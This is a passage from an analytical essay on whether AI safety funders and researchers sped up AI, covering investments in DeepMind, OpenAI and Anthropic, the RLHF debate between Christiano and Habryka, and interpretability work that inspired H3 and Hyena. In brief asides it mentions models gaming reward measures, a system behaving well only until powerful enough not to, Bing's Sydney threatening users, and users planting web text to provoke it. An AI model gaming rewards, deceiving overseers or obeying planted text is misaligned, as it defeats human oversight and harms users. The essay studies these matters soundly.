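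The claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up AI is less well supported. Altman marked it as his opinion, and he had a motive to needle Yudkowsky, who had been blaming him and his rivals for bringing about human extinction. People also became interested in AGI in other ways. Legg has said that a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil set him thinking about it, and Kurzweil had many more readers than Yudkowsky. The post also doesn't indicate how much later these companies would have started without Yudkowsky. It supports the claim that he had some effect on the speed of AI, which he didn't intend, but it is not evidence that he wanted AI sooner, at least after he gave up his institute's original aim.

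### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. Early in 2021 he and Daniela Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, started Anthropic. At least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The founders told Vox that they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start, and that they needed frontier models (the most capable at a given time) to do useful safety research.

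Money from the safety community helped start Anthropic. On 28 May, Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million. Tallinn led it, and the other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder with effective altruist roots. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance, took a board seat representing these investors. Dario Amodei was open about the company's commercial plans, saying it meant to make the research advances needed for "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy those systems.

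Anthropic, then a company of around forty people, announced its second funding round, of $580 million, in 2022. The round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of the most generous donors to effective altruist causes. Two of his closest colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, as did Tallinn. FTX put in $500 million. In its summary of the later court proceedings, the American Bankruptcy Institute dates FTX's purchase to 2021 and puts the resulting stake at about 7.8%.

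FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its administrators had to sell its assets to repay customers. In March 2024 they asked the court to approve the sale of $884 million of Anthropic shares. According to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, the buyers included the trading firm Jane Street, funds that Fidelity manages, and a company associated with Mubadala, an investment fund tied to the government of Abu Dhabi. None of them bought the shares to make AI safe. Even founders who choose investors who share their worries have little control over who owns the shares a few years later.

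### Thiel changes sides

Thiel paid for Yudkowsky's work and his conference in the 2000s. In a September 2025 lecture, he described the twenty-first-century Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, which quotes recordings of the lecture, points out that Thiel is partly responsible for Yudkowsky's career.

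Thiel thinks technological progress has stalled almost everywhere except in computing. In an economy that doesn't grow, one person can gain only if somebody else loses, so he expects stagnation to lead to conflict and then to a world government that promises peace and safety. He sees AI as the main hope of escape, and he thinks people who want to regulate it worldwide in the name of safety are preparing the way for that government. He accepts that AI has its own dangers but thinks a world without growth is more dangerous.

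Yudkowsky has probably changed his mind about whether to build AGI more than Thiel has. In the 2000s, Thiel supported people who wanted to build it, and he still does. Kruppa reports in *Founders Fund Shifts From Caution to Concentrated Bets on AI* that Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, has told its investors it is putting more money behind its largest AI bets, including OpenAI. Thiel's early donations tie the two camps historically, but they aren't good evidence that the people he funded still agree with him.

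### From the forum to the laboratory

Far more people have entered AI companies through jobs than through founding them. From spring 2022, the sociologist Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University studied this route by looking at which research, fellowships and institutions AI safety funders were paying for, and what that money produced. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) describes a tightly connected set of communities with four features: online forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, technical research, and prize competitions with pools of up to $1 million.

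The first of these forms what Ahmed calls a pipeline. A student reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds people discussing it on a forum, and gets advice from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers charity. The student may end up working on alignment at OpenAI. Ahmed adds that a growing number of newcomers have no interest in effective altruism or the far future, but must still go through institutions built by people with those interests. Her main worry is that one set of ideas will crowd out others, such as work on discriminatory hiring software. She doesn't argue that the pipeline makes AI arrive sooner.

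MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, surveyed its former participants in 2024. Nearly 80% of those who replied said they were doing alignment research, and only about 1% said they were working on capabilities. People who had left the field may have been less likely to reply. The categories also hide some overlap, because someone who makes Claude behave better counts as an alignment researcher even if her work helps to sell it.

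Senior people have also moved from safety organizations to AI companies. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had been at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left for Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He thought the decision controversial enough to explain his reasons at length, including his views on safety-focused people who work for frontier companies.

To illustrate this mixing of careers and friendships, Alexander asks readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon works on fossil fuel capabilities and Greenpeace works on fossil fuel safety. Everyone goes to the same parties, and perhaps Greta Thunberg gets bored of protesting and becomes a coal baron. He says AI safety works like this, since two of the largest safety teams belong to the companies that do most to advance AI. The comparison doesn't fit the purpose of the work, however. Greenpeace wants people to burn less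 coal and has no reason to work at a coal mine, whereas many alignment researchers want AI to work properly and need AI systems to study.

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize in April 2025 with the stated aim of automating all work. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI and received much of its early funding from Open Philanthropy. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces that AI companies use to train their models. AI agents practise office tasks in them and receive a score. The founders described the potential market as everything workers earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States alone. The launch upset many people in AI safety, who had thought of Epoch as a neutral source of forecasts for their own side. Safety money had helped train people who then openly set out to speed up AI. But other firms were already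 selling the same kind of training material to the same customers, so Mechanize's effect on the pace of AI is probably small.

### Who else would have paid

Thiel's first cheque to DeepMind would have been the hardest funding to replace. According to the book review of Mallaby's history, he liked the investment in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in it, and by late 2012 he had stopped putting in more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer has some reason to find it bizarre that AGI could be called mainstream in 2012. But if other investors were willing to pay more than Thiel by then, his early money brought DeepMind forward by perhaps two years.

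The safety community's help to DeepMind sped up AI as a whole less than it sped up the company. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto produced the 2012 result that made neural networks popular, and Google researchers outside DeepMind introduced the design behind today's chatbots in 2017. The larger effect may have been indirect. If Google had never bought DeepMind, Altman and Musk would have had less reason to fear it, and OpenAI might have started later or not at all.

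Open Philanthropy made its grant after OpenAI was founded, so the grant can't have caused the founding, but it was a large part of the budget. OpenAI has said that its nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far short of the $1 billion the founders had announced. The grant made up about a fifth of the total raised. It also helped fund OpenAI between Musk's departure from the board in 2018 and Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. Without it, OpenAI might have had to shrink or look for a partner like Microsoft sooner. Any delay would more likely have been months than years, though this is a guess.

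The evidence that ordinary investors could have replaced Anthropic's safety-minded funders is mixed. The founders were famous in their field, and Daniela Amodei told Vox that investors who cared only about returns might not be right for the company, which suggests it had other offers. Schmidt had joined the first round, and Google had invested some $400 million by the summer of 2023. But the first two rounds came to $704 million, nearly half of the $1.45 billion that Anthropic had raised by then. Comparable start-ups were raising much less before ChatGPT. Cohere raised $125 million in early 2022, and Inflection raised $225 million a few months later. Ordinary investors would probably have funded Anthropic anyway, but it would have been smaller until the boom of 2023 let it catch up.

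Money is easier to replace than people. When Anthropic introduced its team in 2021, it listed their earlier work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as developers add data and computing power. That work persuaded much of the industry to build bigger models. Several of the people who did it were in the AI safety community and had joined OpenAI partly out of concern about safety. Google could have done the same work, since it had the computers and had invented the underlying design, but its managers were slower to commit the money. If safety-minded people made AI arrive more than a few months earlier, they probably did so through this work, as employees of a company that already existed.

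Alexander defends the alliance without denying that it speeds up AI. He would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 than from Facebook in 2044, because OpenAI's leaders would at least try whatever safety methods existed, while Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about extinction irresponsible. He thinks a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly slow down the ones that respond to moral criticism. In his example, choosing the more careful company gives the world four fewer years to prepare. Alexander says he made up the dates, and that the answer might be different if the gap were thirty years.

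The choice also leaves out the competition between careful companies. OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind under Google, and Anthropic's founders didn't trust OpenAI. Each new company gave the others one more competitor to keep ahead of.

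## How a safety technique helped make chatbots commercial products

The safety community could have sped AI up through its research as well as through money and staff. The example critics cite most often is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People worried about misalignment developed the method at OpenAI and DeepMind from 2017 onwards, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022. Critics regard this as a capability spillover, an unintended gain in AI capabilities from safety work. Hardly anyone denies that there was some spillover, but people disagree about whether it brought advanced AI closer by days or by months. The answer depends partly on what RLHF does to a language model.

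### How RLHF works

A language model such as GPT-3 first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet. This training gives it a great deal of knowledge, but it tends to write whatever might come next on a web page, which often isn't what the user wanted. In an example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 received a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece. It replied with more requests for stories, as if continuing a page of writing exercises.

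OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help fix this. They wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. Much of the later dispute is about how well ChatGPT would have done if OpenAI had stopped there.

RLHF adds two more stages. For the next one, the model wrote several answers to the same prompt and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one sitting produces a lot of comparisons. A separate network, the reward model, then learned to predict these choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

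P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 2.0 and B has 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and σ gives about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 82% of the time. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

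During training, each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.20 if the contractor picks A and about 1.70 if the contractor picks B. Training changes the reward model's numbers much more when the contractor picks B.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, which makes the method affordable. But the reward model only approximates human judgement. A language model that trains against it without restraint will sooner or later find strange text that scores well and that people dislike. The training objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the starting point. The algorithm tries to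 maximise the average of:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r is the reward. π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the earlier probabilities. The logarithm's average over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so researchers call the second term a KL penalty.

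If β is 0.2, an answer with a reward of 2.0 that has become ten times as likely receives a penalty of 0.46, which leaves 1.54. An odder answer with a reward of 2.3 that has become a thousand times as likely receives a penalty of 1.38, which leaves 0.92. The first answer ends up with the higher score, although its raw reward is lower.

### From a backflip to InstructGPT

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games rather than chatbots. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback. Most people can recognise a good backflip, but it's hard to write a formula that rewards one. The researchers connected this difficulty to misalignment. If people can't specify what they want, an AI system may satisfy the measure they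 gave it while doing something they never intended. The team included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder.

Paul Christiano has since explained why he worked on the technique. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected simple versions to fail for advanced systems, because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and because a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so. He wanted to work on those problems, but before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought training on human judgements was too expensive to be practical, so they had no interest in how it might fail later. He hoped a working version would get people started on remedies, such as using AI assistants to help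 people judge difficult answers.

Christiano next tried RLHF on language models, but a small prototype in mid-2017 wasn't promising. Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI researcher with safety motives, then built a team that got the technique working on them in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Some members began applying it to the models OpenAI sold. Christiano left at the start of 2021.

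The result was InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. The smallest of its three sizes had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), yet contractors preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a unit of total calculation), less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was then better value than training larger ones.

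Here the alignment team itself says, about as clearly as critics could want, that alignment work had commercial value. People preferred the small model's answers to GPT-3's, but that doesn't mean it knew as much or could solve harder problems. RLHF made the models worse at several standard language tests, and the team had to mix ordinary text prediction back into the training to recover most of the loss. RLHF mainly gave users easier access to abilities the model already had.

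Christiano relies on this distinction when he argues that RLHF doesn't add much to the capabilities that make AI dangerous. The distinction is less reassuring if the worry is about investment, because customers will pay for an existing ability that has just become usable as readily as for a new one.

InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways but not in others. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But when users told it to be offensive, it was more offensive than GPT-3, because it followed instructions better. A model that follows instructions well is also more useful to someone with bad intentions until its developers train it to refuse harmful requests.

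### ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said at launch that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies. The underlying model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training early that year. OpenAI credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful answers.

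OpenAI's leaders had shelved ChatGPT that autumn to work on more specialised products, according to a *Forbes* report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). They changed their minds in November, after those products failed to catch on inside the company. Staff who bet on the number of users in the first week guessed 100,000 at most, according to another account Willison quotes, but ChatGPT reached a million within five days. By January it had about 100 million, according to estimates in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023).

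So the people who knew RLHF best didn't foresee what it would help set off, which makes it harder to accuse them of recklessness. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls Christiano and others arguing before ChatGPT that if RLHF removed an important obstacle to selling AI, people who cared mainly about capabilities would already be working on it. That reassuring argument is weaker if even the experts on RLHF didn't foresee its effects.

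### Ten billion dollars

In early 2023 Christiano publicly defended his work on RLHF, and Habryka challenged him. Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only real difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that it was worth about $10 billion in extra AI investment, most of which he put down to RLHF. (The figure is the same as that of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, but Habryka meant the whole industry, including what Google spends internally.)

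Christiano thought this was far too high. If Habryka gave that much credit to ChatGPT, and similar credit to GPT-3, better chips, Google's decisions and the existence of OpenAI, the total would be many times the actual variation in AI investment. Habryka then put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion and supposed that it could easily be 50% higher or lower from year to year. If half of that variation depends on which products succeed, products account for $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is between 8% and 20% of that.

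Christiano also noticed that his objection was partly mistaken, because he had assumed that the effects of independent causes simply add up. If a hundred independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion, many cancel out, and the typical total swing is $100 billion (the square root of a hundred, times $10 billion) rather than $1,000 billion. So there could be many causes as large as the one Habryka proposed.

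Once he knew how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure, which is 2–5% of a total of $200–500 billion. He guessed that a rise of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. Overall, he estimated that the ChatGPT release brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16.

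Most of the gap comes from two assumptions. Habryka thought money attracted by ChatGPT was more likely than other AI spending to go towards AGI, and counted each dollar as three to five times as important. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's one or two weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks, close to Habryka's range. The rest comes from the second assumption, a smaller chance that ChatGPT made the race between companies much worse. Neither man had data for either assumption, and Habryka said he was very unsure of his multiplier.

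The total is also doubtful. Another participant calculated that if four large technology companies each invested $50 billion in AI in 2023, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, assuming $300,000 per person for salary and twice that for equipment. He guessed that the four companies would spend about $50 billion combined. A smaller total makes it harder to believe that ChatGPT added $10 billion, but if it did, the effect was larger than 2–5%.

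Christiano's best argument against a large figure is that ChatGPT caused a shock because the public had fallen behind on what language models could do. He thought people would have caught up anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4. That happened in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on investors, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by 15 weeks, and AGI by less, because progress doesn't depend only on money. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks can therefore be right only if ChatGPT did lasting damage that GPT-4 would not have done. It may have, for instance by drawing in more competitors while OpenAI was unprepared for them. But GPT-4 was also trained with RLHF, so this limit applies to the decision to release ChatGPT in November, not to the technique.

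These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka thought RLHF was responsible for at least half of its impact, or at least 4 to 8 weeks on his figures. Christiano's estimate for his own work is much lower. He guesses that he was among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not the top ten, and that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years. Over four years, three tenths of a percent is a little over four days.

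### Whether imitation would have been enough

Christiano claimed that supervised fine-tuning on good conversations, a simpler method than RLHF, would have had much the same effect on the public. If so, RLHF doesn't explain ChatGPT's success. He thought ChatGPT made the difference because anyone could talk to it easily and for free.

The InstructGPT experiments only partly support his claim that RLHF adds little. Contractors ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a careful prompt, the supervised model, and finally InstructGPT, the RLHF model, so imitation brought a good part of the improvement. But RLHF also added a lot, since contractors preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model about 73% of the time.

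OpenAI also sold one model trained with RLHF and one trained without it. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, text-davinci-002 used supervised fine-tuning, while text-davinci-003, which OpenAI announced two days before ChatGPT, used RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the newer model was modestly better on similar tasks. But the older model had also learned partly from its own highly rated answers, so the realistic alternative to RLHF was a cruder use of human ratings. A company that had never thought of collecting ratings would have been further behind than this comparison suggests.

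Average quality may be the wrong thing to compare, because a company that puts its name on a chatbot worries most about the worst answers. Habryka thought RLHF was much better at preventing those. In February 2023, he believed that the chatbot Microsoft had added to its Bing search engine was a natural experiment. In some conversations it called itself Sydney and insulted or threatened users, and an outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best method produced a chatbot no company could sell.

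Sydney is weak evidence, partly because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. It could also search the web, so users could provoke it by planting text online for it to find, which they couldn't do with ChatGPT. And it repeated itself more than text-davinci-002 or Google's LaMDA, a chatbot that also lacked RLHF, so Microsoft may simply have done its supervised training badly. Habryka disagreed and offered to bet on it. Another commentator has since listed Sydney among the failures caused by RLHF, so even Sydney's lack of RLHF, which made it look like an experiment, is in dispute.

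John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that he thought repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 could have produced something close to ChatGPT, according to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a machine-written summary of the interview. If the summary is right, this supports Christiano's position, since Schulman knew both methods well. It doesn't settle how much cost and delay the extra rounds would have added, because a company would have to discover that one round isn't enough and then pay for several.

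With supervised training alone, OpenAI would probably still have had an impressive chatbot, but it would have embarrassed the company more often. It is hard to say whether OpenAI would have released it, because its leaders nearly shelved the better chatbot they did release.

### Whether others would have done it

Christiano also argues that somebody else would have used RLHF once it was worth money. The 2017 paper supports him. In it, Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings, and say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. They claim credit for making it work with deep neural networks and much more complex behaviour. So the safety researchers scaled up a central idea that came from outside their community.

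Habryka replied that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up RLHF by the time of ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. That overlooks DeepMind, which had recently introduced Sparrow, a chatbot also trained with human feedback, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. But DeepMind employed Legg, who had worked on the 2017 paper, and Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI. All three companies known to have RLHF in 2022 therefore employed people from the same small group, as one would expect if the technique was hard to acquire without them.

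The two men also disagreed about Schulman. Christiano said that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models because GPT-3 worked so well, and would have done RLHF or something equally good without any push from safety researchers. Habryka thought Schulman cared about safety and might have held back if someone had made a strong case that RLHF would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Christiano's argument seems stronger, because Schulman had already developed the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used, and by 2022 he worked for a company that needed its models to follow instructions.

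A more awkward objection to the claim that others would have developed RLHF is that, according to Habryka, people used to justify working on it by saying that it might well not happen without them. If they now say it was bound to happen, they can't also claim all of its benefits. Christiano replies that he always expected RLHF to come eventually, and that doing it early was valuable because safety researchers could then start on the next problem.

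This answer is consistent, and it could even favour him on balance, because a two-year head start helps researchers immediately but gives companies little until their models are good enough to sell. However, Christiano admits that most of the follow-up work, such as having AI systems debate each other, didn't go well with models as weak as GPT-3, so it mostly had to wait for stronger ones. He calls this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, since he could have left RLHF to others and spent the time on something else. He had expected the follow-up methods to work with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

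### The argument from small numbers

Christiano thinks large estimates should arouse suspicion even before looking at RLHF in detail, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillovers, he would expect them to accelerate overall progress by less than 1%, or at most about five weeks over ten years. He guesses that adding 10% more researchers who were trying to improve capabilities would speed things up by only about 3%, because researchers often duplicate each other's work and progress depends heavily on computing power.

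This is a sensible first guess, and it helps correct the idea that anything a safety researcher publishes must matter a great deal. But it's an average, and an average is a poor guide to the most important member of a group. Most safety papers probably have no effect on the speed of AI progress. One in a hundred might have a large effect, and RLHF is the obvious candidate, since people picked it out because of how much it seemed to matter. Christiano accepts that the details of a particular case can overturn the general rule, but he thinks his critics rarely look at them closely.

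He thinks safety-minded people have plausibly sped AI up mostly in a different way, by training large language models, GPT-3 above all. In his view, this wasn't a side effect of safety research, and they knew they were advancing capabilities and thought it was worth it. He also thinks safety advocates should object to companies that generate hype, not to researchers who make products work better. He cites Anthropic as a company that avoided hype, since it had trained a very similar chatbot well before ChatGPT came out and used it for research without publicity, although showing it off would have helped to raise money.

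Christiano also argues that slowing AI down by withholding RLHF would be partly self-defeating. People would go on underestimating what language models can do, and when they found out, investment would jump from a lower base and progress would be more abrupt. He thinks most useful safety research will happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so he would rather they had more time then than earlier. If he is right, speeding AI up by a week in 2022 does less harm than speeding it up by a week later. His argument depends on investors being able to catch up quickly, which is difficult if they first have to build chip factories and power stations.

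Habryka worried more about Google and Microsoft joining the race than about the lost weeks. He considered them less careful than the specialised laboratories and expected their commitment to AI to make regulation harder. Another participant thought large companies might welcome rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, and that a sudden run of startling products could increase public support for regulation.

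### RLHF since 2023

Preference training has since become simpler. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists several methods that work without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. It starts from the RLHF objective. Some algebra shows that the model which maximises that objective contains the rewards implicitly. The reward of an answer equals β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], plus a number that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Since the preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards, this extra number cancels out:

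P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log [π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)])

Developers can therefore adjust the language model directly until this formula fits people's choices. Another method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable, rather than pairs of answers.

Developers now also use reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests, so no one has to compare answers. They have used this kind of training to produce the reasoning models of recent years, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Model-Maxxing* (Bigio, 2025), an OpenAI workshop for software engineers, taught supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning side by side as options for different jobs. Human preferences still matter where no automatic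 check exists, for example in judging tone or whether a refusal was reasonable. But RLHF in its 2022 form is now one part of a longer process, and much of the recent gain in capabilities has come from the parts that don't use human preferences.

Researchers found substitutes for RLHF within a year or so of ChatGPT's release, and human feedback hasn't been the main source of capability gains since then. Both facts seem to support Christiano, but the substitutes are weaker evidence than they look. They came after ChatGPT had shown how valuable preference training was, and the inventors of DPO started from the same objective that the RLHF researchers had used. Their speed is evidence of how quickly the field improves a method that has already made money, but not of how long the field would have taken to try it.

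RLHF may also have led to reasoning models, an effect neither man counted in 2023. Reasoning models are trained in much the same way as in the last stage of RLHF, where a language model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm makes the better ones more likely. OpenAI's RLHF teams had built tools and gained experience for doing this with large models years before, which could have saved some time. Still, reinforcement learning with automatic scores is older than RLHF, and engineers had used it for games long before chatbots. Once language models could sometimes solve hard problems, many people would have thought of rewarding them for it.

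On this evidence, RLHF seems more likely to have brought AGI closer by a few days to a few weeks than by several months. The higher estimates depend on most of Habryka's assumptions being true at once: that a chatbot trained only with supervised learning would have failed, that nobody outside a small circle would have used RLHF soon, and that the money ChatGPT attracted was unusually effective at bringing AGI closer. The first two are plausible, and Christiano has not disproved them. The third began as a guess, and the estimate is multiplied by it.

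## Whether interpretability research makes models more capable

RLHF changes how a model behaves, so it was always likely to affect products. Interpretability researchers study the internal computations that produce a model's outputs, and they can do this without changing the model. Many safety researchers hope this work will let them catch a model that is deceiving people. But people who understand how a model works may also find ways to build a better one. The best-documented case of this began at Anthropic with the discovery of a mechanism called the induction head.

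### Induction heads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind most chatbots, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens when the model predicts the next one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the latest token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it there. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

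The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the next position, so B's position also records that A came before it. The second finds a position whose recorded predecessor matches the current token and copies the token at that position. This works for any A and B, even random tokens that never appeared together in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed early in training, just as the models suddenly became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted with them. They suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, though their evidence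 for large models was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that switching off these heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on one in-context learning task, while a model with 3 billion did badly but still beat chance.

Olsson and colleagues gave safety as their reason for this work. They hoped that reverse-engineering a model would let people anticipate its problems. The paper gives no guidance on building a better model.

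### H3 and Hyena

Attention is expensive because the model compares every token with every earlier one. For n tokens, the work grows roughly as n². State-space models avoid this by carrying a running summary of the text, called the state:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ and yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the new input, xᵢ is the state after reading it, and yᵢ is the output. Training sets the values of A, B, C and D. In early versions, these values stayed the same at every step. The state doesn't grow with the text, and a standard shortcut, the fast Fourier transform, lets developers train on a whole sequence of n tokens using computation that grows roughly as n log n. For 1,000 tokens, n² is a million and n log n is about 10,000 (with base-2 logarithms). For 100,000 tokens, they are ten billion and about 1.7 million.

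These models took little compute but were worse than transformers at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues gave small models two tests in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and should answer 2. Attention scored 100%, while two earlier state-space models scored 86% and 78%. In the other test, which they named after the induction head, the model has to give the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. The same two state-space models scored 36% and 7%, where guessing would score 5%.

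Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier models lacked two abilities: remembering a token that comes after a particular event, and comparing tokens across the text. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. One part of H3 stores the previous token for one step. If that token was "a", a multiplication lets the current token, 2, into a longer-term memory. When "a" appears again, another multiplication retrieves the 2. H3 scored 99.8% on recall and 100% on the induction test. On ordinary web text, it cut the gap with a transformer from more than 3 points to 0.4 in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token.

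*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised the design and matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training computation, for texts of about 2,000 tokens and models of 335 million parameters. At 64,000 tokens, its layer ran 100 times faster than attention. The speedup would be about 4,000 times based on the formulas alone, but they don't account for how well each method uses the chips.

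Both papers credit interpretability research for their tests. Fu and colleagues describe theirs as "inspired by" the work of Olsson and colleagues, and Poli and colleagues call theirs "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". The tests showed what was missing, but the mathematics of the new layers came from elsewhere. Even the recall test wasn't new, since Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for it.

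### Whether to publish

H3 worried people in AI safety, and in 2023 the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan collected opinions on whether interpretability researchers should publish at all. The main argument against publishing is that capabilities researchers will probably find a use for the findings first, because they far outnumber alignment researchers and are working on an easier problem. One participant thought Anthropic's work on transformers was excellent but that publishing it had probably done harm.

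Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thought the danger would grow as the field succeeded. He believed researchers would have to understand language models well enough to write one by hand before they could reliably detect deception. He expected understanding models that well to carry a high risk of very large capability gains, because people had found current designs mostly by guesswork. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said he would prefer that interpretability researchers share results freely among themselves, keep them from everyone else, and promise not to use them to improve capabilities.

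Another participant pointed out a gap in the argument from numbers. If there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more may not add much, but a single workable approach to alignment could be extremely valuable. This is a good reply if interpretability produces such an approach, but by 2023 it had produced few. The best example anyone gave was activation addition, which steers a model by adding numbers to its internal computations while it runs.

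Chan replied at the time that such designs rarely last and that adding computing power usually works better than clever structure. Researchers had credited interpretability with improvements before, but as far as he knew, none had reached a state-of-the-art model. He also noted that if hardly any ideas last, a long run of harmless papers is weak evidence about the next one, and a single idea that does last could matter a lot.

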